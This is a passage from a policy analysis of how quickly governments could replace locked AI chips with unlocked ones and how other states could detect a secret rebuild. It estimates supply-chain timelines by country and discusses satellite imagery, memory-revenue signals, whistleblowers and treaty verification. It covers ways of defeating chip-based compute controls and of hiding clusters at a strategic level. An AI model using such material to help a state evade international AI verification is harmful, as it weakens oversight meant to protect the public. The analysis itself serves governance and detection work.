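As of July 2026, every Blackwell die made in Arizona still had to be flown to Taiwan for packaging, and no plant in the United States made or packaged HBM, according to James (2026), in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. Micron, one of the three large HBM makers, is American but makes its HBM in Asia. James expects the plants that would fill these gaps to start in 2028 at the earliest.

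| Missing step | Planned American plant | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Interposers, the silicon bases that connect dies and memory | GlobalFoundries, New York | First half of 2028 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Arizona | By 2029 |
| Advanced packaging | Amkor, Arizona, second phase | Construction finished by the end of 2029 |

Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* gives the interposer date and notes that the deal does not cover attaching the dies and memory. Brown (2026), in *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap*, gives the date for TSMC's plant. Nvidia has paid Amkor, an American packaging firm, $1.5 billion in advance for capacity. Amkor says in its risk disclosures that the Arizona site may open late or not at all (The Next Web's *Amkor is taking its Arizona chip packaging campus to $12bn*).

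Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico, which is why the table has "partly". Nvidia would have to adapt its chips to Intel's method, and it would still need HBM. At eight stacks per Blackwell, the smaller cluster would need 320,000 stacks and the larger one about 2.7 million. The HBM for American chips goes to Taiwan, where TSMC attaches it, so there is probably little in the United States to requisition.

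### Ordering unlocked chips from American firms

No one appears to have published an estimate of how long the United States would need to replace locked chips with unlocked ones from its own firms. The times below are illustrative and assume that every supplier cooperates. The times for making and packaging wafers are based on JP Morgan's estimate of about three months at TSMC for an older process, with more time added for newer ones.

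| Step | Time | Who outside the United States could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Change the design | 0 to 6 months | Nobody essential |
| Make new masks | 0 to 2 months | TSMC; Japanese suppliers of mask materials |
| Make the wafers, package and test | 3 to 6 months | TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung, ASML and their governments |
| Deliver and install | 1 to 2 months | Foreign server assemblers |
| Total | 4 to 16 months | |

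The time for the first two steps depends on where the lock is. With flexHEG, Nvidia could use the same logic dies and leave out the second processor and its enclosure. Wafers already in the factory would become unlocked chips, and the first of these could arrive within weeks.

A lock inside the die, such as Petrie's embedded off-switch, would take longer to remove. The quickest solution might be to return to the last design without a lock, if TSMC still had the masks. Nvidia could also leave the security blocks in place and rewire them to always let the chip run. If only the wiring changed, TSMC would need just a few new masks and could use part-finished wafers that had not yet reached the changed layers.

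Nvidia could keep the lock and change who controls it. If it replaced the public key in the security blocks of new chips, the American government could sign its own licences. This would not change chips already in service with the old key in their silicon.

A redesign saves time only if it keeps the chip's outline the same. Manufacturers customise each interposer to the size and position of the dies and memory, according to Tom's Hardware, so a die of a different size would also need a new interposer.

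TSMC runs its Arizona factory with its own methods and staff. The US government could seize the factory or order it to prioritize unlocked chips, but it could not order engineers in Taiwan to help when a process went wrong. ASML could also withhold parts for its scanners. A factory might run for a while on the spare parts and staff it already had, but nobody has tested how long.

Packaging and memory are the easiest steps to block. If Taiwan refused to package unlocked chips, or South Korea refused to supply HBM, the 4-to-16-month total would no longer hold, because the government would have to wait for the American plants. Volume packaging there would start in 2028 or 2029, and volume HBM production possibly later. If the break came in late 2026, the delay would be at least one to three years.

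Washington has many ways to discourage other governments from cutting off the United States, and a government that did so would put its own chip industry at risk. Nvidia is TSMC's biggest customer, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026), and Taiwan depends on American military support. American companies supply chip-design software and many of the machines in Taiwanese and Korean factories. ASML makes light sources for its scanners in California.

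For now, the US government would not need to produce chips domestically, because it could requisition enough unlocked chips for a single frontier run. Domestic production becomes decisive only after locked chips have replaced most of the existing unlocked chips.

### China

China is the only country in the table that has at least partial capability in every column and does not depend heavily on other governments' cooperation. Chinese firms already package about 1.5 million Ascend chips a year, but China gets only a "partly" for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because its memory makers supply too little of it.

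The rating for packaging could get worse. Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its chips between the 950 and the 970. Because SMIC's next process will add little density, Epoch AI concludes that most of the gain must come from larger dies or from more dies in each package. A larger package is more likely to have a fault, and each failure wastes more silicon and memory. Chinese packagers are also trying to catch up with TSMC while it advances. TSMC expects to increase the size of its packages about two and a half times between 2026 and 2028.

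### Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands

Taiwan has the strongest chip manufacturing of any country. TSMC was building 13 advanced factories and packaging plants there, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It was also converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm work and moving capacity between its 7, 5 and 3 nm processes, so Taiwan's government could probably redirect production to AI chips quickly. Qin and Yang (2026) report in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* that the city of Taibao is becoming one of the world's largest packaging bases.

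Taiwan's own firms design few leading AI chips, but TSMC holds the masks for Nvidia's chips. In an emergency, Taiwan could make Nvidia's dies without Nvidia's permission, though it would need working firmware for them. The HBM would have to come from Micron's Taiwanese operations or from Korea. Taiwan also imports almost all its fuel, so a blockade could stop the factories and the data centres.

South Korea comes closest to making a whole AI chip on its own. Samsung makes advanced logic and HBM and packages chips itself, and SK Hynix leads the world in HBM. Rebellions, a Korean start-up, has designed an AI chip that Samsung manufactures with Samsung memory. But Samsung does far less packaging for AI chips than TSMC, and Korean designers have no software to match Nvidia's. South Korea is also slow to build data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre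 takes 40 months from approval to first operation, and they found no major AI cluster in the country in public records.

Japan is a year or two from making advanced logic in volume. TSMC's second factory there will use a 3 nm process and should start volume production in 2028 (UDN). Micron makes HBM in Japan, and Japanese firms supply many of the materials used in chip packaging, but the country has no leading AI chip designer. Its greatest advantage is its supply of the chemicals, mask materials and machines that every advanced factory uses.

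The Netherlands has ASML but little else listed in the table. The Dutch government can greatly delay other countries' chip factories by controlling ASML's exports, but that control gives it almost no ability to build a cluster of its own. If it lost its locked chips, it would have to buy replacements like any other customer.

All four governments would struggle if the others cut off their supplies. Samsung and TSMC can't expand their most advanced lines without ASML's scanners or run them for long without Japanese chemicals, and TSMC's packages are useless for frontier AI without high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

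### Rich states without chipmaking

France, India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) could afford a cluster but could not make the chips for it. At Epoch AI's figure of about $40,000 per B300, 100,000 H100e of chips would cost roughly $1.6 billion, and 830,000 H100e about $13 billion. To rebuild, these governments would therefore need as long as it takes to find a willing seller and house the chips.

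| Country | Typical time to first operation, 100 MW |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 months |
| United States | 24 months |
| United Kingdom | 34 months |
| South Korea | 40 months |
| Germany | 42 months |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues based these figures on completed and announced projects and left out early land planning. Each figure is very uncertain, and the UAE's does not account for the recent war between the United States and Iran. The war disrupted Emirati ports, and by one estimate the cost of insuring $100 million of assets in the Gulf rose nineteenfold to $5 million. Iran's military has publicly threatened a data centre that OpenAI is planning in the UAE, so a government that relied on the Gulf for computing would have to defend its data centres as well as build them.

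France has abundant nuclear power and has identified sites where large AI data centres can connect quickly, but it starts from a small base. Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the one Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. Europe's only large advanced packaging plant, in Portugal, works mainly on car chips (The Next Web). TSMC's German factory will serve car makers and industry rather than AI.

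India has many experienced chip designers, most of whom work for foreign firms, but no factory for advanced logic chips. Construction speed varies enormously. The American company Colt started running a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai six years after buying the land. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that India would be a more attractive location than the United States if it built as fast as the UAE.

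None of these countries could develop its own chips in time to matter. TSMC says that it takes more than five years to develop a technology, prepare the capacity and reach high volume, and five to seven years for A14, its next major process. Its chief executive told investors that "there are no shortcuts." TSMC needs this long even though it is the world's most experienced manufacturer and every supplier is willing to sell to it.

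### Russia and Iran

Russian firms have designed their own processors, but they relied on TSMC to make the best ones until sanctions stopped this in 2022. Neither Russia nor Iran is known to have a factory for advanced logic, HBM or AI packaging. Russia has plenty of gas and electricity, though a rebuild would compete with the war in Ukraine for funding. Iran has had repeated power shortages and a war on its own territory.

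Both would depend on smuggling or on China. Blablová and Rahman note that American rules make it risky for companies anywhere to use Huawei's chips, but that risk matters little to a government already under sanctions. Huawei's limited output is a bigger obstacle. If China gave Russia 5% of the 880,000 H100e it was expected to make in 2026, Russia would get 44,000 a year and need 27 months to collect 100,000.

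### How far China's record carries over

China took five to six years after losing access to TSMC to replace the company's AI dies in volume. Several advantages made that possible, and most countries in the table lack them.

China had years of warning, and it kept access to foreign machines and parts after the first export controls. Huawei was still using TSMC dies and Korean memory in 2025. A state that lost all its suppliers at once would not have this transition period.

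Huawei also had years to improve its chips and software without holding up China's AI research, because Chinese developers could use Western hardware in the meantime. Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. By contrast, replacement chips would have to work almost immediately after a lock dispute.

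China's large home market may be its hardest advantage to copy. Huawei can spread the cost of its designs and factories over more than a million chips a year, while France would have to pay for a similar effort to fill a few clusters. For a small country, cooperating with a chipmaking state is more realistic than imitating China.

TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024, so it took more than four years to build one factory abroad for a process the company already used at home. The project had American subsidies and no trouble buying machines. A wealthy country should expect to take about as long with TSMC's full support, and longer without it.

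In some ways, a government could do better than China's record suggests. Beijing did not run its chip industry as an emergency programme, and a government that put AI chips ahead of phone chips and ordinary memory could produce many more AI chips in the same factories. Government orders cannot speed up everything, however. A factory can finish a few urgent wafers sooner by moving them ahead of others in the queue for each machine, but it cannot do this when every wafer is urgent.

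The most useful lesson for the United States from China's experience is that slower memory can substitute for HBM. Huawei made half its 2026 chips with slower memory because it could not get enough HBM. If the United States lost access to Korean HBM, its government could ask Nvidia or AMD for a similar chip, and might get one before domestic HBM was available. The country would start with better designs, software and logic factories than China has, but less advanced packaging and almost no recent experience of working without foreign suppliers.

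### An agreement to sell only locked chips

Supplier states could make rebuilding much harder by agreeing to sell only locked chips and to withhold parts from anyone who makes unlocked ones. No such agreement is publicly known to be in force. The closest detailed proposal is the Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. It would allow a state to import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified the state's AI regulation. It would start with a register of individual chips, then add random audits of their locations, and later add controls on the chips themselves.

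Only a few countries would have to cooperate to stop a government from rebuilding frontier compute. According to the proposal, each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could together stop almost any government except China's.

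| Country | Main source of new unlocked chips today | With an agreement that China does not join |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Its own designers, with Taiwanese packaging and Korean HBM | Slower memory, or a wait for American plants in 2028–29 or later |
| China | Its own factories, plus imports and smuggling | Its own factories |
| Taiwan, South Korea, Japan | Their own factories and each other's parts | A state that broke the agreement would lose the others' parts |
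| Netherlands, France, India, UAE | Purchases from Nvidia and others | Smuggled older chips, or purchases from China |
| Russia, Iran | Smuggling and China | Smuggled older chips, or purchases from China |

An agreement would most affect the countries that now buy their chips. It would affect China less, since China already has to manage without most foreign suppliers, although newly smuggled Nvidia chips would no longer be much use to it.

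The agreement probably could not bind the United States. The United States imports almost all its finished AI chips, so the rule could in principle apply to it. But the four supplier states are all American allies or partners, and they would have to act together against the country that protects them. The United States has also already used trade policy to move production onto its own soil. The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes TSMC's investment plans to the trade and investment deal announced in January 2026.

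The suppliers will also lose some of their leverage over the United States. About 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2 nm and more advanced chips will be in Arizona once the company completes the factories it has announced, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. If packaging and HBM plants open there as well, a refusal by Taiwan or Korea to supply an American government would delay it much less. An agreement meant to bind the United States would therefore have to cover factories on its own territory and let inspectors check what they make. Such an agreement would be easier to negotiate before those plants open than afterwards.

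China could undermine the agreement from outside by selling unlocked Ascends to countries that rejected the agreement's terms, but it would have few to spare for the next few years. Huawei is projected to produce just under a million H100e in 2028 using Chinese HBM. A customer that received a tenth of that output each year would need about a year to collect 100,000 H100e and more than eight years to collect 830,000.

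## How outsiders could detect a secret rebuilding programme

Suppliers can refuse to sell parts for unlocked chips only if they know that a government is making such chips. If a rebuild takes ten months and other governments notice it in the second month, they have eight months to cut off supplies of tools and memory, inspect suspicious buyers or threaten sanctions, compared with one month if they notice it in the ninth.

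Secrecy also slows the rebuild. A government that wants to avoid attention can't recruit engineers openly or put all its chips in one huge new data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 20 separate sites with 5,000 H100s each, which share one training run at a 30% higher cost than a single site. If the extra 30% were all time, the 146-day run in the Grok 4 example would take 190 days. The 30% is only illustrative, but training across several data centres is possible, as Google has already done it with its Gemini models.

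If a government publicly breaks with its keyholders, outsiders will probably expect it to replace its chips, because they know it has lost the use of them. They are more likely to miss preparations made before the break, and those preparations could shorten the rebuild to almost nothing.

### Signs at each stage

The warning times below are rough estimates from the cases in earlier sections.

| Stage | Visible signs | Who could see them | Warning before the cluster runs | Innocent explanations |
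|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipping chip factories | Tool orders, hiring of specialists | Toolmakers, investors, export-control officials | About 2 years | Phone chips, ordinary memory |
| Making chips | Purchases of wafers and chemicals | Suppliers, customs officials | 3 to 8 months | Phone chips, ordinary memory |
| Stockpiling | Trade records, company revenues | Financial analysts, customs officials | Weeks to years | Higher prices, new customers |
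| Building a data centre | Cleared land, substations, power lines, cooling | Anyone with satellite images | 4 to 24 months | Commercial data centres, warehouses |
| Running the cluster | Electricity use, heat, staff movements | Grid operators, intelligence agencies | None | Aluminium smelters, desalination plants |

The two-year figure is based on CXMT's experience. It bought tools for HBM in 2024 and was still making only small batches in late 2026. Outsiders can sometimes see such purchases in a toolmaker's accounts. Epoch AI looks at Besi, the leading maker of machines that bond finished dies directly onto a wafer, a technique Huawei needs for stacked chips. Chinese customers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year.

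Epoch AI calls a rise in China's share of Besi's sales a noisy signal. A Chinese maker of flash memory already uses a technique similar to Huawei's, and China's share would also rise if Besi sold less elsewhere. EV Group, whose machines matter even more for Huawei's method, is a private company that publishes no sales figures. Judging by the accounts, Chinese firms seem to be equipping themselves for advanced packaging, but outsiders can't tell from the accounts what those firms intend to package.

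Recruitment can give almost as much warning. DeepSeek began looking for data-centre managers in Ulanqab at least 20 months before it expected the site to open. But commercial developers hire the same kinds of staff, so job advertisements are weak evidence of a secret programme unless the employer is hiding what it does.

Purchases of wafers and chemicals would reveal very little in China, because the 8,000 wafers needed to make 100,000 H100-equivalents of Ascend chips are 1% to 3% of what SMIC's advanced lines can process in a year. The same purchases would be much more suspicious in a country with no advanced chip factory.

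*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for hidden data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. The paper suggests that watching these factories and critical equipment such as EUV scanners could probably prevent secret chip production for years. For China, inspectors would also have to track older scanners, because SMIC makes AI chips without EUV.

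### Smuggled memory in company accounts

Analysts can use public revenue figures to estimate how many chips smuggled memory could supply, as Epoch AI did for HBM sold to China. The Samsung distributors CoAsia and Faraday publish their revenues every month, so a sudden jump is visible within weeks. Epoch AI assumes that all revenue above their normal level comes from HBM sold to China at $15 per gigabyte. For 2026, this gives enough memory for 80,000 Ascend 950DTs.

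Working backwards from that result shows roughly how much extra revenue it requires, if a fifth of the packages fail and a fifth of the memory goes to companies other than Huawei:

- memory in the finished chips: 80,000 × 96 ≈ 7.7 million gigabytes
- including failed packages: 7.7 million ÷ 0.8 = 9.6 million gigabytes
- including other companies' share: 9.6 million ÷ 0.8 = 12 million gigabytes
- extra revenue: 12 million × $15 = $180 million

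The estimate depends heavily on the assumed price. Chinese chipmakers often pay several times the normal price for foreign HBM, and at $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would pay for only about 27,000 chips. Some or all of the increase could come from lawful sales of other products, especially in a year when memory prices were rising. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative and advises readers to treat it as a scenario.

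Investigators can use revenue data to decide which companies to look at, but they need invoices or shipping records to establish what a company sold and to whom. Trade statistics are also inconclusive on their own. The gap between Malaysian and Chinese records of server shipments suggests smuggling, but it may also reflect differences in how the two countries classify goods.

### Satellite images of two data centres

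The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests what outsiders can learn about large data centres from ordinary daylight satellite images. It covers a site the developer Khazna is building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis. It compares dated images with company announcements, permits and documents from the local electricity utility.

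In overhead images with a resolution of half a metre or better, an analyst can usually recognise the main parts of a large data centre. The hall is a very large building with a flat, pale roof. Substations have transformers and steel frames, backup generators stand in rows beside the hall, and cooling towers have large round fans. A similar hall with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

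In Ajman, the images contradicted one of Khazna's announcements.

| Date | Khazna's announcement | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | None | Two construction yards |
| October 2024 | Work has begun; operation by the third quarter of 2025 | A marked-out site with disturbed ground |
| April 2025 | Steel structures complete; first phase due in December 2026 | Foundations still unfinished |
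| August 2025 | None | Steel frame nearly complete |
| November 2025 | None | Roof well advanced |

The October 2024 image was free and had a resolution of only ten metres, so even cheap images can reveal the start of a large project. The yards appeared five months before Khazna announced the data centre and 31 months before it expected to finish the first phase. But the two construction yards could have been for almost any project, and the analyst knew their purpose because Khazna later stated it.

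The images of Colossus, which showed three substations, also helped the analyst estimate the site's power. The utility had published capacities of 8 and 150 megawatts for two of them. The third was about the same size as the 150-megawatt one, so the analyst inferred that it had the same capacity, and the utility's later plans confirmed this.

Epoch AI's method of counting cooling equipment gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts for the whole Colossus site, compared with a published capacity of 300 megawatts. At 170 megawatts per 100,000 H100s, the figure used earlier, that range equals about 118,000 to 294,000 H100s. The site had about 200,000 chips. An analyst who didn't know which chips the site used would have a much wider range, from 87,000 H100e if the chips were Ascend 910Cs to about 450,000 H100e if they were Blackwells.

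Images can also show that a rule has been broken. Aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus. According to the federation, xAI had permits for 15 at the time. xAI began removing turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

Daylight images can't show chips, indoor cooling or how hard the computers are working. Clouds can hide a site for weeks, and some of Amazon's data centre designs have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Images taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of racks the builder has planned, but only if somebody was already watching the site. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even a very large data centre without already knowing where it was.

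Thermal images may help, because roofs, chillers and substations give off heat when a cluster runs. SatVu, a commercial imaging company, launched a satellite in March 2026 that can measure heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres. The federation recommends research on such images but has not tested them.

### Cluster sizes that could escape notice

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 AI chips if it already had the chips. Such a cluster uses about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes, and the world has around 500 data centres with more than 10 megawatts of capacity. As of 2024, more than 80% of data-centre electricity went to non-AI work, so most of the sites inspectors visited would have no AI chips.

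According to the paper, searching for data centres might work if only clusters of more than 50,000 chips mattered. This fits the satellite study, which concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, or about 42,000 to 83,000 H100s at 1.2 kilowatts each.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* rates methods one country could use to check on another. It gives cluster sizes in H100 equivalents (H100e).

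| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking the supply chain | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
| Intelligence sources and interviews | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
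| Watching the black market | No rating | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | No rating | No rating |
| Monitoring electricity | Very useful | Very useful | No rating | No rating | No rating |

These ratings are based on judgment rather than tests. The draft treaty presents satellites as more effective than the other two sources do, partly because they would mainly be used to check sites that governments had declared. Inspectors would also visit places with unusually high electricity use, including aluminium smelters, to check that nobody had converted them into data centres. The missing rating for the black market at 100,000 H100e is hard to justify, since the same document estimates that 100,000 to a million H100s have already been smuggled into China.

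The draft treaty allows time to find smaller clusters, even when governments cooperate. Inspectors would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. They could take two years to reach the smallest clusters the treaty covers, which are just over 16 H100e.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments on still smaller clusters, using less than 8 H100e, which Scher considers effectively undetectable. That is too few chips to train a frontier model, but a government could use them to keep improving its algorithms while it waited for more, and better algorithms would reduce the number of chips it needed. Scher notes that ideas often have to work in larger experiments before they are useful,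 and those are easier to detect.

The chances of detection depend heavily on what the government wants to do. The 900 to 2,300 H100e that would serve 1,000 weapons designers are too few for satellites or electricity data to reveal reliably. A new single-site cluster of 100,000 H100e would probably attract attention during construction, and a campus of 830,000 almost certainly would.

Outsiders can't rely on new construction as a warning if the government uses existing data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the VNET campus in Inner Mongolia, for example, already has enough chips for the Grok 4 training run. Satellite images of the campus would look much the same whether its chips were serving ordinary customers or training a model for the state.

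### Whistleblowers and inspections

People who work on a secret programme may be the best source of information about it. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among eight ways to detect or deter covert AI projects, followed by intelligence work, interviews and inspections. He suggests rewarding them on the model of the US financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

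Scher's ranking is informal and covers secret research as well as secret clusters. Financial fraud is also a poor guide to how many people would report a secret military project, since informants could face prison or worse. Still, a large rebuild needs electricians, cooling technicians and suppliers as well as AI researchers, and any of them could reveal it.

Inspections could settle many doubts, but governments have been reluctant to demand them. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have never used their right to request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, even though the other state has no right to refuse.

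### Combining weak signs

Several unreliable signs can be much more informative together than separately. Suppose a country has 1,000 large industrial sites, and exactly one of them hides a training cluster. Analysts look for three signs, with these illustrative probabilities:

| Sign | Chance at the secret site | Chance at an innocent site |
|---|---|---|
| New high-capacity power line | 90% | 20% |
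| Strong heat from roofs or cooling equipment | 80% | 10% |
| Unusually tight security | 70% | 10% |

If the signs occur independently, then:

- chance that the secret site shows all three: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50
- innocent sites expected to show all three: 999 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 2.0
- chance that a site with all three is the secret one: 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 2.0) ≈ 20%

Judged by the power line alone, a site would have less than a half-percent chance of being the secret one. Looking for all three signs together would greatly improve the odds, but four out of five sites that had them would still be innocent, and half the time the secret site would not be among them.

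Real signs are rarely independent. An aluminium smelter, for example, needs a large power line and gives off a lot of heat. If half of the innocent sites with new power lines also gave off strong heat, about ten innocent sites would show all three signs, and the chance that a flagged site was the secret one would fall to 5%.

Information from a different kind of source helps more. Suppose an informant has a 30% chance of naming the secret site and a 0.5% chance of naming any particular innocent one. If the informant names a site that already has a 20% chance of being the secret one, that chance rises to 94%. If the false-alarm rate were 10% instead of 0.5%, the same tip would raise the chance only to 43%, and the case would still be weak after four separate signs.

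A 20% chance would be a good reason for an inspection but a poor one for sanctions or an attack. In the first version of the example, inspectors would have only two or three sites to visit.

### The Beijing Military City claim

Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, suggests that a military complex under construction southwest of Beijing could hide a huge data centre. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people can. The complex covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction. Webster argues that the site has room for a very large computing cluster, a nearby lake that could help with cooling, and a military purpose that explains the heavy security.

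He also writes that his preliminary, non-specialist review found no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there. The site has an ordinary explanation, since Grey Dynamics' *China's Military Ambition Seen in World's Largest Command Center* reports that military experts expect it to replace the Chinese armed forces' existing command centre in the Western Hills.

A new command centre would need land, guards and underground rooms whether or not it had a data centre, so these features barely change the probability that Webster is right. He points out that China would try to conceal a secret programme, so the lack of evidence doesn't disprove his idea, but it doesn't support it either. Finding nothing should halve the odds that a large data centre exists if a review like his had a 50% chance of finding one that was there, but would hardly change them if that chance was only 5%.

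Epoch AI's HBM estimate is also speculative, but it starts from a measured rise in revenue that investigators could trace to particular sales. Webster's claim shows only that the site could hold a data centre. To support it, investigators would need to find something unlikely at a command centre, such as a power supply of hundreds of megawatts or large deliveries of AI servers.

### When the government rebuilds openly

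If a government announces that it will replace its locked chips, other governments don't need satellites to discover the programme. They can still use satellites to measure its progress, but the outcome depends on how quickly they respond. In the Megaspeed case, American officials took 26 months from first inspection to blacklisting, longer than many of the rebuild times in earlier sections.

The draft treaty would require a withdrawing country to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to surrender or disable its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking machines. Finke recommends only four months' notice. A long notice period would slow a country that obeyed the rules, but it could also hold back members that needed to respond to a country that broke them.

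A government determined to leave the treaty might ignore either period. The draft treaty provides for sanctions and export controls, with narrowly targeted military strikes as a last resort. It acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea after the country left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and tested a weapon.

Countries would choose differently between secrecy and speed. China could work openly and immediately use its own factories and largest data centres, although it would probably lose its remaining foreign supplies. A government that imports its chips has more reason to hide a rebuild, because its suppliers could stop deliveries as soon as they learned of it.
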